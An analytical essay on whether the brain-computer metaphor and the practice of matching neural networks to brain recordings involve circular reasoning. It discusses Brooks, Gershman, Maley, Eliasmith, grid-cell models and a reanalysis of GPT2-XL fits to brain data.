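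When another listener pressed him for an alternative, he admitted he hadn't given one, then sketched a mathematics of how small pockets of order join into larger ones. Without a developed rival, it is hard to tell whether researchers are stuck with the computational metaphor or have kept it because nothing else works as well. Chalmers's reply also creates a problem for his own side, because if every process Brooks mentions counts as some kind of computation, calling the brain a computer explains very little about how it works.

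### Related complaints about the metaphor

The New Atlantis describes a similar circle among AI enthusiasts. People who believe a computer could replicate the mind tend to describe the mind in computer terms, with the senses as "inputs" and the brain as "hardware". That description makes the mind sound like something a computer could run.

In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) consider how this affects the public. They point out that people describe minds as computers and computers as minds, saying that a colleague lacks "bandwidth" or that a laptop is "sleeping". They argue that the two directions of the metaphor have become entangled, so that people think the mind is less complex than it is and the computer wiser than it is. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that advocates of computer-assisted teaching had reduced education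 to something like training reflexes.

Unlike Brooks, Baria and Cross take no position on whether the brain is a computer. They grant that it may be one under an abstract mathematical definition, but they point out that a gun is also literally a hole-puncher, and nobody should advertise it as one. Their example of harm is a dispute at Stanford's medical centre in 2020, when administrators blamed an "algorithm" for giving them Covid vaccines before front-line staff. It was a simple formula that a few people had written, yet protesters cursed the algorithm. The dispute illustrates how technical language can hide who made a decision, though the word "algorithm" doesn't compare computers to brains. Baria and Cross also cite experiments in which changing a metaphor, such as calling crime a "virus" or a "beast", shifted people's attitudes. Those experiments make their claim about AI plausible but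 don't test it.

Cobb's complaint is about a succession of metaphors more than a circle. *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* (Matassi, Martinez and Mishra, 2023) summarises his account of how, once anatomists had revealed the connections between neurons, people pictured the brain as a set of wires, then as a giant electrical device full of switches, and then as a computer. Brooks has used the same history. BCS's *Deus ex machina a convenient metaphor* quotes him as saying that earlier metaphors for the brain "have not stood the test of time" and that he doubts the current one will. This record is a reason for caution, but the older comparisons were partly right. Neurons do carry electrical signals over long fibres, and a better metaphor might similarly keep part of the computer comparison.

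The neuroscientist Romain Brette asks what it means to call the brain a computer. He wants to know what its program is and who gets to program it. These questions are easy to answer for a laptop, because someone writes the program separately and can replace it without altering the chip. But when a person learns to ride a bicycle, the connections between neurons change, and it isn't obvious whether to call that new software or a new machine. Brooks thinks the computational description of the brain is too narrow, while Brette's questions raise the possibility that it isn't yet clear enough to be right or wrong. In the same collection, Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap take nearly the opposite view of such questions, and their paper's title calls the debate useless and "a matter of semantics".

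The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is concerned about applying levels of description like Marr's to the brain. Engineers build computers in layers so that a programmer can understand the software without knowing about the transistors, but nobody designed the brain to be understood that way. Describing the brain's procedure while ignoring its chemistry may be a good simplification, but it doesn't show that the brain itself keeps the two apart. If the brain doesn't, even a correct account of its algorithms could leave out something that affects how they run, and engineers who copied the algorithms would have no way of noticing.

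## Whether the circle is a fault in the reasoning

Brooks complained that researchers model brains and computers on each other, but he did not say exactly what is wrong with that. The problem could be at least three different things. Brain models run on computers, which may prevent them from describing anything but computers. Neuroscientists may have taken their concepts from computing, in which case engineers who copy the brain get back their own ideas. Or people who expect to build minds by copying brains may be assuming what they need to show. A researcher could make any one of these mistakes without making the others.

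### Models that run on computers

Running a model on a computer does not make it a model of computers. Weather models run on computers, but they describe air pressure and rain. A model's subject depends on what its numbers represent, and its accuracy depends on whether its predictions match what happens. *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (Richards and Lillicrap, 2022) makes the related point that simulating a bouncing ball on a computer does not make the ball a computer. By the same reasoning, the fact that brain models run on computers is no evidence that the brain is a computer.

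The medium does impose some limits. A digital computer moves a simulation forward in separate steps, while a neuron's voltage changes continuously. Suppose a neuron is 10 millivolts above its resting voltage and loses the excess at a rate of one twentieth of what remains per millisecond. The exact solution leaves about 3.68 millivolts after 20 milliseconds. A program that takes steps of one millisecond gets 3.58, and one that takes steps of 10 milliseconds gets 2.5. With steps of 40 milliseconds, the program subtracts twice the excess each time, so the voltage swings between 10 above rest and 10 below it forever. A modeller who mistook that rhythm for a brain wave would be describing the computer. The modeller can easily check for this error by shortening the steps and seeing whether the rhythm persists.

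Computers also round their numbers, usually to about 16 digits. In a system where small differences double every second, an error in the sixteenth digit grows as large as the quantity itself in less than a minute. Errors grow more slowly in weather forecasts, and forecasters deal with them by running many forecasts from slightly different starting points. A brain emulation might similarly drift from what the original person would have thought next, yet still have the kinds of thoughts that person has. The noise in real neurons is far larger than these rounding errors, so a brain that depended on such precision could hardly work.

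Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, argues that the brain is probably an analog computer, which a digital machine can only approximate. He takes the need to approximate as a sign that the two work in fundamentally different ways. This difference matters more to someone who wants a machine that works as brains do than to someone who wants good performance, because smaller steps and more digits can often make the approximation as close as the task requires.

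The most serious limit would be on what any program can compute. In 1936 Turing and the mathematician Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a formal logic, whether it is valid. If brains could solve problems of that kind, no digital model could fully reproduce them, however small its steps. Richards and Lillicrap note that some people have claimed brains can do this, but nobody has convincingly demonstrated it. Unless someone does, modellers have good reason to check their digital models for errors but little reason to give up on them.

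### Concepts that came from computers

Brooks's objection is stronger when it concerns concepts. Suppose neuroscientists describe the brain as storing, retrieving and processing information because that is what computers do. An engineer who copies their description will build a machine that does these things, and could have built it without consulting them.

Richards and Lillicrap argue that "computer" need not be a metaphor, because the brain is literally a computer in the sense computer scientists use. They apply the word to any physical system that could in principle compute whatever an algorithm can, given enough time and memory. A person qualifies, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program by hand, but a thrown ball does not, because it can compute only its own path. Outside computer science, people who write about the brain usually mean something like a laptop,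 which works through a program one step at a time, and the brain is clearly not a computer by that standard.

They may be right, but their conclusion gives an engineer nothing to copy, because a laptop meets the definition as well as a brain does. Richards and Lillicrap think the useful question is what kind of computer the brain is, but Brooks's worry applies again to any answer that uses words like "code" and "memory". The pencil-and-paper argument also repeats a familiar point. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk, so a clerk can do what the machine does. This shows that people can follow rules, but not that their neurons work by following them, just as a police officer can do a traffic light's job without having the same mechanism inside.

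Maley proposes a test for computation that a brain could fail. On his account, a device computes if it contains physical representations and a mechanism that manipulates them by responding only to the property that represents. A digital chip might hold the number 86 as 1010110, using five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0, while an analog machine might hold it as 86 volts. Changing those voltages in the right way counts as computing, unlike warming the chip with a hair dryer.

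Maley's biological example is a moth that bats hunt. The louder a bat's calls, the faster the moth's hearing organ sends pulses along its nerves. At a low rate the moth turns away from the sound, and at a high enough rate it makes sudden, erratic movements such as folding its wings. Maley says that the pulse rate represents how close the bat is, and that the moth's circuits compute with it. If an experimenter made those nerves fire rapidly in a silent room and the moth flew calmly on, that would count against his claim.

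Maley's definition is more informative than the mathematical one, but it depends on what counts as a representation, and Maley admits that neuroscientists use the term imprecisely. If any cell that responds to anything counts as representing something, almost nothing would fail the test. The two definitions also conflict over devices such as the slide rule, which is a computer for Maley but not for Richards and Lillicrap, because it cannot run every program. People who agree that the brain is literally a computer may therefore mean quite different things.

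Maley's account weakens Brooks's history of the circle. The human computers of Turing's day used slide rules as well as written digits, so Turing captured only part of what they did, and analog devices are much older than his machine. Someone who finds Turing's notion too narrow can widen it without abandoning computation. But the wider notion is a problem for Hassabis's plan to copy the brain's algorithms without its material. On a slide rule, adding two lengths multiplies the numbers marked on them, and it is hard to say what the procedure would be without the lengths. Maley suggests that Marr's distinction between algorithm and implementation may not apply to analog computation at all.

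### Why looking harder is not enough

Gershman (2021) argues in *Just looking* that neuroscientists can't escape the circle by setting aside borrowed concepts and simply describing what they observe. He thinks no scientist has an "innocent eye", a phrase he takes from the critic John Ruskin, who wanted painters to see patches of colour as an infant does, without knowing what they depict.

One of his examples is a discovery that looks like pure observation. Hubel and Wiesel had spent hours showing images to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, but the cell hadn't responded. It fired as they slid a glass slide into the projector, and they eventually worked out that it was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge. They weren't testing a hypothesis about edges, but they already knew what an edge was. Without that concept, they couldn't have said what made the cell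 fire.

Computer analysis doesn't remove the problem. One team analysed brain scans of people listening to sounds without telling the program what patterns to expect. It found six patterns. Four matched features such as pitch, one matched speech and one matched music. Gershman asks how the team could have told a meaningful pattern from garbage if the pattern hadn't matched anything they could name. He adds that experimenters often set aside cells they can't interpret, so the published picture of the brain may be tidier and closer to existing concepts than the brain itself.

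Many of the most influential concepts in neuroscience came from outside biology. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) lists several. Neuroscientists took their account of efficient coding from information theory, their account of how vision handles coarse and fine patterns from Fourier analysis, and a model of memory from statistical mechanics. In each case, people had developed the mathematics without studying neurons.

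This strengthens Brooks's objection. He described a history in which neuroscientists happened to rely on computing, but if Gershman is right, they had to rely on something, and computing was available. It is also harder to see how engineers could get new principles from the brain, since anyone who recognises a principle there must already have much of the theory needed to describe it.

However, the circle is not completely closed, because some concepts on Gershman's list came from physics. Joseph Fourier developed his analysis to study heat, and statistical mechanics began as a theory of matter. Neuroscience can therefore bring ideas into machine design that did not originate in computing. An engineer could have taken these concepts directly from physics, but might not have known what they were good for.

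### How measurements correct a borrowed concept

A borrowed concept can also lead to measurements that don't fit it. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel reported that lengthening an edge beyond the area a cell normally responds to made the cell fire less. A simple edge detector shouldn't do that. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard explained it by predictive coding, arguing that such cells signal only the error in a prediction. Suppose a piece of an edge produces a signal of 10. If the edge is short, the surroundings do little to predict that signal, so the prediction might be 2 and the cell's response 8. If the edge is long, the rest of it makes each piece predictable, so the prediction might be 9 and the response only 1. Rao and Ballard trained a network to predict images, and both the response to edges and the weaker response to long ones emerged without anyone building them in.

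The measurement revealed a problem with the old concept, but this replacement took another 31 years and a new theory, and neuroscientists still dispute it. Scientists and engineers can also leave a mismatch between concept and data unresolved. Hubel and Wiesel found in 1959 that certain visual cells respond to areas ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across. The designers of image-recognition networks nevertheless assumed that the units in a layer were identical copies, each processing a different part of the picture. Gershman points out that this assumption contradicted the biology but was extremely useful, because it greatly reduced the number of weights to learn. It was good engineering, but the reasoning would have become circular if someone had cited the networks' success as evidence that the brain's cells are identical.

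A sceptic might reply that measurements can't correct a concept if scientists need the same concept to make them. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this problem with early thermometers in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, scientists had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, but they couldn't measure the true temperature without a thermometer they already trusted.

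People first judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold. Early instruments matched that sense well enough for people to trust them somewhat, and people then used the instruments to correct it. If someone takes one hand out of hot water and the other out of cold and puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermometer gives one reading. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without needing a true standard by checking whether those of the same type agreed across the whole scale. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, even though they matched at the freezing and boiling points of water. Air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred them.

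The history of thermometers shows that scientists can start from a concept they can't justify and still improve it. Edge detectors seem to have gone through a similar correction. But Regnault's test, which checked whether thermometers agreed, could only eliminate bad ones, since instruments that share a fault will also agree. Brain researchers have a particular reason to worry about shared faults, because if they build a model and interpret their recordings with the same concepts, the two may agree for that reason alone. Temperature is also a single quantity that many different materials respond to, which lets scientists compare independent thermometers. It is not clear that neuroscientists have an equally good way to compare independent instruments.

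### Whether Eliasmith assumed his conclusion

Begging the question is a different fault, in which an argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. The clearest example of this charge in the debate concerns Eliasmith's forecast in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015) that people would build machines with human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years. Eliasmith is a philosopher at the University of Waterloo whose laboratory built Spaun, a brain model that performs eight perceptual, motor and cognitive tasks. He based his forecast on maturing theories of the brain, rapid improvements in brain-like chips and robots, and unprecedented spending by governments and companies. He doubted that bigger computers would be enough without better theories.

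Daniela Hill of the University of Mainz wrote a commentary on the essay. She acknowledged that Eliasmith had not presented a formal argument, but reconstructed one to bring out his assumptions:

1. Advanced technology alone does not enable us to build brain-like models for artificial agents.
2. If we can build such models, we have both advanced technology and biologically inspired hardware.
3. Therefore, if we have both, we can build such models.

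The argument confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones, as Hill says. Its conclusion reverses the second premise. Anyone who can bake a cake has an oven and flour, but it doesn't follow that anyone with an oven and flour can bake a cake, since they may have no eggs. Hill also called the argument a *petitio principii*, the traditional name for a circular argument, but this is wrong because the conclusion repeats neither premise.

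In his reply, Eliasmith observed that the reconstruction was a non sequitur, not a circle, and offered another version:

1. If we have a good theory and the technology to implement it, we can build an agent with a mind.
2. We have a good and improving theory, and will have the technology within fifty years.
3. Therefore, we will be able to build an agent with a mind within fifty years.

This argument is valid, but whether it succeeds depends on what "good theory" means. If it means a theory good enough to build a mind from, the first premise is almost true by definition, but the second assumes most of what is in dispute, so the argument begs the question. If it means a theory that fits what scientists know about perception, movement and memory, the second premise is plausible, but the first may be false because the theory might leave out something that minds need.

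Eliasmith can reply that he never meant to offer a proof. He describes his essay as a series of considerations that make the conclusion likely. He also calls the difficult problems of algorithms and integration perhaps the most fragile part of his forecast, which suggests that he wasn't assuming a finished theory. So his forecast isn't circular, though it may be too confident.

Eliasmith's way of recognising a mind is more vulnerable to the circularity objection. He declines to define "mind" and expects people to judge partly by behaviour, partly by theory and partly by similarity to familiar minds. Designers who copy the brain make their machines resemble us on purpose. If observers then decide that a machine has a mind mainly because it resembles us, their judgement mainly reflects what the designers built in. Hill objects that the essay offers no criterion beyond what people find convincing.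 Eliasmith answers that behaviour helps to identify minds but is no substitute for theory. This is reasonable, but it depends on a theory that his essay doesn't try to provide.

### How much a match is worth

Evidential circularity means counting as support for a model a finding that the model was built to reproduce. Probability theory shows how little such a finding is worth. The rule for revising a belief after a match between a model and a finding is:

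odds after = odds before × (chance of a match if the model is right ÷ chance of a match if it is wrong)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives a model a 50% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 1. If the modellers kept adjusting it until it reproduced a finding, and could have done so whether or not it was right, the ratio is 100% divided by 100%, or 1. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 1 and the credence at 50%, even after ten more findings of this kind.

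Now suppose that the modellers never used the finding, and that a match has an 80% chance if the model is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1, and the credence rises to 80%. The test was also risky, because if the finding had gone the other way, the ratio would have been 20% divided by 80%, and the credence would have fallen to 20%.

| Result | Chance if the model is right | Chance if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | A credence of 50% becomes |
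|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match that any model could be adjusted to give | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Match that only half of wrong models could be adjusted to give | 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| Match with an independent finding | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Failure to match an independent finding | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |

If a model has few adjustable numbers, as in the second row, a good fit to data is some evidence for it, because many wrong versions of the model couldn't be made to fit. The fruit fly model had only one freely chosen number. It also predicted the unexpected effect of a group of taste neurons before anyone had tested for it, which is the kind of evidence in the third row.

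The same arithmetic applies when neuroscientists validate an engineer's algorithm by finding it in the brain. Gershman regards such a finding as a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, though neither necessary nor sufficient. But his own argument about the innocent eye suggests that neuroscientists who are looking for a particular algorithm may describe ambiguous recordings in its terms. If they would report finding it 90% of the time when it is there and 60% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and a report would raise a 50% credence that the algorithm is there to 60%. Further studies would add little if they all shared the same bias.

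### Edelman's robots

The biologist Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on antibodies, seems caught in the circle. He argued that the brain is not a computer, because a computer needs a program and unambiguous input, while an animal has no programmer and meets a world without labels. Yet he and his colleagues tested their theories by simulating brains on computers. They built what they called brain-based devices, which were robots whose simulated nervous systems followed the layout of real brain regions.

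Edelman could consistently simulate the brain on a computer while denying that it is one, just as a meteorologist can simulate the atmosphere without believing that the atmosphere is a computer. He also took his main concept from immunology rather than computing. The immune system produces a huge variety of cells and multiplies those that happen to recognise an invader. Edelman proposed that the brain likewise begins with a great variety of circuits and strengthens the ones that prove useful. But his devices still relied partly on concepts from computing, because their simulated units worked much like standard artificial neurons.

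One of these robots, Darwin X, had to find a platform that its camera couldn't see. It learned to head for the right spot, and some units in its simulated hippocampus came to respond only in particular places, as cells in a rat's hippocampus do. Nobody had programmed those responses, but the designers had known about such cells for decades, had copied the anatomy of the region that contains them, and could adjust the model until it worked. The match is therefore evidence, with a likelihood ratio above 1, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about something nobody had yet measured.

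### When the loop teaches something

Attention, the transformer's way of relating words, is now part of the circle, because researchers have proposed counterparts to it in the brain. If neuroscientists confirm one, engineers may cite the brain as a reason to keep using attention.

Researchers could learn something from the exercise if they commit in advance to a result that other theories don't predict. The predicted difference in fibre numbers between language regions only partly qualifies, because so much else could produce it. A serious rival from outside computing would also help, such as the theory of control and synchronisation that Brooks suggested for jellyfish. The data could then favour one account over the other, whereas with a single candidate they could at best fail to refute it. Researchers would also need to report the cells that fit neither account, since those are the most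 likely to require a new concept.

The reasoning would be circular if researchers selected cells because they resembled parts of a transformer, adjusted a transformer until it matched those cells, and then concluded that the brain uses attention. They would probably have reached the same conclusion whatever the brain was doing. An engineer who built attention into the next machine because of that conclusion would be copying the transformer rather than the brain.

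## Whether matching brain recordings shows that a machine works like a brain

Research that compares artificial networks with brain recordings can come close to this kind of circular reasoning. Engineers build a network loosely based on the brain, neuroscientists find that its activity predicts recordings from real brains, and some then conclude that the brain works like the network. For example, *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* notes that the activity of language models maps onto people's brain responses to speech and text, and that the mapping depends mainly on the models' ability to predict upcoming words. It says this suggests that learning to predict words is enough to make a model converge on "brain-like computations". Whether that follows depends on what the match consists of, and therefore on how researchers measure it.

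### Two ways of measuring a match

The usual method is to predict the recordings from the network's activity. Researchers present the same sentences or pictures to a person and to the network, and note how strongly each unit in one layer of the network responds. They then take one recording site, such as an electrode or a small block of tissue in a brain scan, and find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best reproduces its responses:

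predicted response = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + … + b

Finally, they test the sum on sentences they held back. They repeat this for every site and layer and often report the layer that does best.

The network itself doesn't change, but the researchers fit a great many new weights. A layer of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019 that many of these studies use, has 1,600 units, and one popular experiment has only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a weighted sum can reproduce almost any responses, including random ones, so only the held-back sentences provide a real test. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, score that test as follows:

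R² = 1 − (the model's average squared error ÷ the average squared error from always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives a squared error of 10 and the network gives 8, R² is 0.20, so the network explains 20% of the variance.

The network's score of 0.20 is better than it sounds, because even a perfect model wouldn't reach 1. A brain region responds a little differently each time it receives the same sentence, and no model of the sentence can predict this variation, or noise. Researchers can estimate the noise by repeating the sentences. If it is independent each time, the correlation between the responses to two repetitions equals the share of the variance that is not noise. This share is called the noise ceiling, and it is the most that any model could explain. If the ceiling is 0.25, the network's 0.20 is 80% of it.

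Suppose, in the same invented example, that an untrained network with the same layout and random weights explains 0.16, or 64% of the ceiling. Training then accounts for only 16 of the 80 percentage points. Someone who reported only the 80% might conclude that the network had learned to process language as people do, even though four fifths of the match was present before training.

The percentage also depends on how accurately the ceiling is estimated. If the true ceiling were 0.32, the same network would explain 62.5% of it. The ceiling excludes noise but not irrelevant signals. Feghhi and colleagues cite a finding that brain scans of people listening to stories show a ramp at the beginning. If the ramp appears every time, it counts as explainable, and predicting it raises a model's score.

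In the other common method, representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how much the brain's responses to each pair of pictures differ, do the same for the network, and correlate the two sets of differences. Suppose the brain's responses to a dog and a cat differ by 0.2, to a cat and a chair by 0.8, and to a dog and a chair by 0.9, while the network's differ by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. The dog and cat are most alike in both, but the least alike pair is the dog and chair in the brain and the cat and chair in the network. One common measure takes every two pairs and checks whether the same one has the larger difference in the brain and the network. It then subtracts the disagreements from the agreements and divides by the number of comparisons, which here gives (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

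Both methods can be too lenient. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) point out that a single network unit could account for thousands of brain cells in a weighted sum. Similarity analysis sometimes fails to distinguish between networks with different designs, and it can also fail to distinguish between theories. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* compared two accounts of the inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway that responds to objects. One account described pictures by category, such as animals or faces, and the other by their features. The two explained the same component of the variance, which is not surprising, since animals have eyes and chairs don't. The match therefore can't show which of the two the brain uses.

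### What a correlation allows one to infer

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the reasoning they find in this field:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with them.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes the first premise about anything as complex as a brain. Multiple realisability, the fact that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, counts against it. A clockwork clock and a digital clock can show the same time all day, but opening one reveals nothing about how the other works.

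The reverse premise, that a model will correlate with human data if it does what people do, is much more plausible. But using that premise and a correlation to conclude that a model does what people do is affirming the consequent, because it treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Hill's reconstruction of Eliasmith's argument has the same flaw.

Guest and Martin also accuse researchers of treating matches as evidence that a network is like a brain, but never treating mismatches as evidence against it. Adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to fool vision programs, can make a network label an obvious panda as a gibbon. If researchers infer from a correlation with human judgments that a network sees as people do, this failure should count against that inference. Instead, they usually conclude that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism.

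The logical point is correct, but scientists often affirm the consequent reasonably, as a doctor does when inferring measles from a rash. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same form, and they don't want to hold scientists to the rules of deduction. As with the likelihood ratios above, the value of a match depends on how probable the match would have been if the machine worked in some other way. Researchers can investigate that by testing how well the recordings match models that plainly don't work like a brain.

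*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* calls an analysis circular if it tests a model in a way that the model almost always passes and then accepts the model for passing. Its comic example is "cosmicity", or resemblance to the universe. Brains and the universe both consist of billions of nested, interacting parts, so a brain would easily beat a random network on cosmicity. This result would add nothing to what anatomists already know. A new idea should have to beat the best existing explanation. By the paper's estimate, more than three thousand studies in a decade had this problem. Those studies concern brain networks, but the same mistake is easy to make with artificial ones.

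### Networks that predict the visual cortex

Some of the best-known matches come from vision. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes a 2014 network by Yamins and colleagues, with four layers and 1,250 outputs. Its designers developed it using entirely different categories of objects from those used later, when it was compared with monkeys' brains, so they hadn't tuned it to the test pictures.

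*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports how well another network that engineers had trained to classify objects predicted recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. After correction for noise, the correlation reached 0.88, which corresponds to about 77% of the explainable variance. The network's earlier layers were better at predicting an intermediate visual region, and its later layers the inferior temporal cortex. This order is more interesting than the size of the correlation because nobody trained the network to follow it, but any network that builds large features out of small ones might show it.

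Comparisons with worse networks make the fits less impressive. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) report in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* that the best networks explained about 60% of the variance in the inferior temporal cortex, but networks substantially worse at recognising objects explained just 5% less. In brain scans, training improved predictions by only about 5–10% for most visual regions. Doerig and colleagues report that networks better at engineering tasks used to predict the brain better, but that this no longer holds for newer designs. If solving the task well forced a network to work as the brain does, task performance and brain prediction should have kept improving together.

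Networks also behave differently from people and monkeys. In one study that Saxe and colleagues describe, networks confused dogs with guitars, which neither people nor monkeys did. People and monkeys tended to have trouble with the same individual images, but the networks had trouble with different ones. People also coped far better than the networks when experimenters added visual noise.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has criticised network models of vision on similar grounds. Guest and Martin quote a 2020 paper in which he and his co-authors expect a network with the right mechanisms to resist bizarre adversarial images and to fall for the visual illusions that fool people. This standard is probably too demanding for an engineer who wants a reliable camera, but it is fair for anyone who claims that a network sees as people do.

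### Grid cells that modellers put in

A grid cell, one of Hassabis's examples from 2012, fires when an animal reaches any of several places that together form a hexagonal pattern. Several teams trained recurrent networks to do path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements, and reported that units resembling grid cells emerged. This seemed to explain why brains have grid cells.

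Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They found that networks almost always learned path integration but almost never developed grid-like units. To get such units, modellers had to choose and fine-tune the outputs they trained the network to produce. Even then, Schaeffer and colleagues say, the units lacked key properties of real grid cells. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), a follow-up by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, suggested that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from grid-like units in trained networks.

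The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) is more favourable to the models. It describes networks that have to represent position efficiently and keep track of movement (path integration). The demand for efficiency produces hexagonal patterns by itself, and path integration makes the patterns of different cells line up. Several groups have obtained grid cells using somewhat different mathematical methods, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one team's settings. But all of them knew what they hoped to find, and one team designed its network with the grid cells already divided into modules.

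The review also notes that theorists had earlier worked out by hand a mechanism for path integration that relies on a special type of grid cell, and that no one has reported finding this mechanism in a trained network. In Marr's terms, the networks may help explain why a grid pattern is useful without showing the procedure by which the brain produces and uses it. Someone who wanted to copy that procedure into a machine would still have to look for it in animals.

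### Language models and the timing of sentences

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL fitted best, and in one set it reached 100% of the noise ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit better, and untrained transformers did surprisingly well. The team took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language, and that the transformer's design may make its computations more brain-like.

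In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings. They found that the original study had chosen its test samples at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used in the fitting. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity shortly before and after, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. Using neighbouring sentences in the fitting therefore made the brain activity for a test sentence easier to predict.

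To show how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that encoded only which samples belonged together and how close they were in time. With no information about language, it predicted all three sets of recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When the team held back whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline necessarily scored zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but remained above zero.

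The team then looked for simpler explanations of the fit that remained. They used the position of the words or sentences and the rate at which words arrived. For one dataset they added static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers whatever the context. To continue the invented example, suppose such features explain 0.17 of the variance alone and 0.21 together with the network. The network adds 0.04, a fifth of the 0.20 it explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 80%. The real figures were of this order or higher:

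| Recordings | People | Share of GPT2-XL's fit explained by timing alone, with random samples held back | Share explained by simple features, with whole passages, sentences or stories held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, reading passages | 10 | over 80% | over 85% |
| Electrodes, reading sentences | 5 | over 50% | over 80% |
| Brain scans, hearing stories | 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

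Position and word rate alone explained over 98% of the fit of an untrained GPT2-XL to the brain recordings. Feghhi and colleagues had already shown how random weights could carry such information. One step in the network turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so their sum over a sentence is larger for a longer sentence. The network also adds a fixed set of random numbers for each position in the text, which makes its representations of sentences at the same position similar. Neither effect involves understanding language, and together they remove the evidence in these recordings that transformers are naturally brain-like.

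The link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared once the team held back whole passages for testing and compared only models that take context into account. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* gives another reason to doubt the link. It describes language models deliberately trained to predict brain activity badly that still model language well, so modelling language well apparently doesn't depend on predicting brain activity well.

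The reanalysis also has limits. Two of the datasets have only five people. In the statistical test that Hadidi and colleagues used, a difference among five people counts as significant only if it points the same way in all five, so a failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises as a sentence goes on, which reflects the building up of its meaning. Some of what a model of position predicts may therefore be real language processing. Hadidi and colleagues say that their results don't discredit the whole field. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one held back samples at random, and larger studies with longer stories often find that models that predict words better also fit brain recordings better.

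*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also reports a confound: information about position is key to a model's fit with brain recordings, though several models scored above average without it. The paper applies the same procedure to three other transformers, for contrast with models trained only on natural language, and concludes that the fit is specific to human language. If that holds up, not just any transformer would produce the fit. It could still reflect the statistics of language, which people and models both learn, rather than a shared procedure for processing it.

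### Judging the models over time

Doerig and colleagues think critics are wrong to reject network models because of particular failures. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that each scientific research programme has a core of assumptions that its members protect and a belt of hypotheses that they test and replace. Here the core is that artificial networks, defined by their layout, training data, goals and learning rules, offer the best way to understand the brain's computations. The claim that one particular network models human vision belongs to the belt. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Similarly, modellers learn from adversarial images that today's networks lack something that makes human vision robust.

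The history of astronomy also shows the risk. Astronomers found Neptune by looking for an unseen planet, but when they tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, they found nothing, because the fault lay in Newton's theory. Doerig and colleagues accept that a programme can degenerate. To avoid this, it has to keep producing new predictions, some of which come true. They judge their own programme highly progressive. They cite, for example, networks trained to label and caption pictures, which can improve on word frequency alone in predicting the order in which children learn words.

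This is a good defence of using networks to state and test theories about the brain. It doesn't justify concluding that an existing network works like a brain because it fits some recordings. Doerig and colleagues themselves say that very different systems can predict the same behaviour or brain activity, so a network has to match people at several levels before anyone can say it performs a task in a human-like way.

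### Predictions that could fail

The circularity objection is weakest against results that could easily have turned out differently, such as the fruit fly model's prediction about taste neurons. It is often weak against mismatches too, because researchers don't adjust a network to produce errors such as confusing dogs with guitars. A good fit avoids the objection only to the extent that it exceeds what untrained networks and simple features can achieve.

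Using a network to control brain activity is a harder test of the network than using it to predict recordings. Doerig and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers use a network to design images that should strongly activate a chosen neuron or area, then show them to the animal. The images may look like nothing the animal has seen, so a network that had only learned regularities in ordinary photographs could easily fail.

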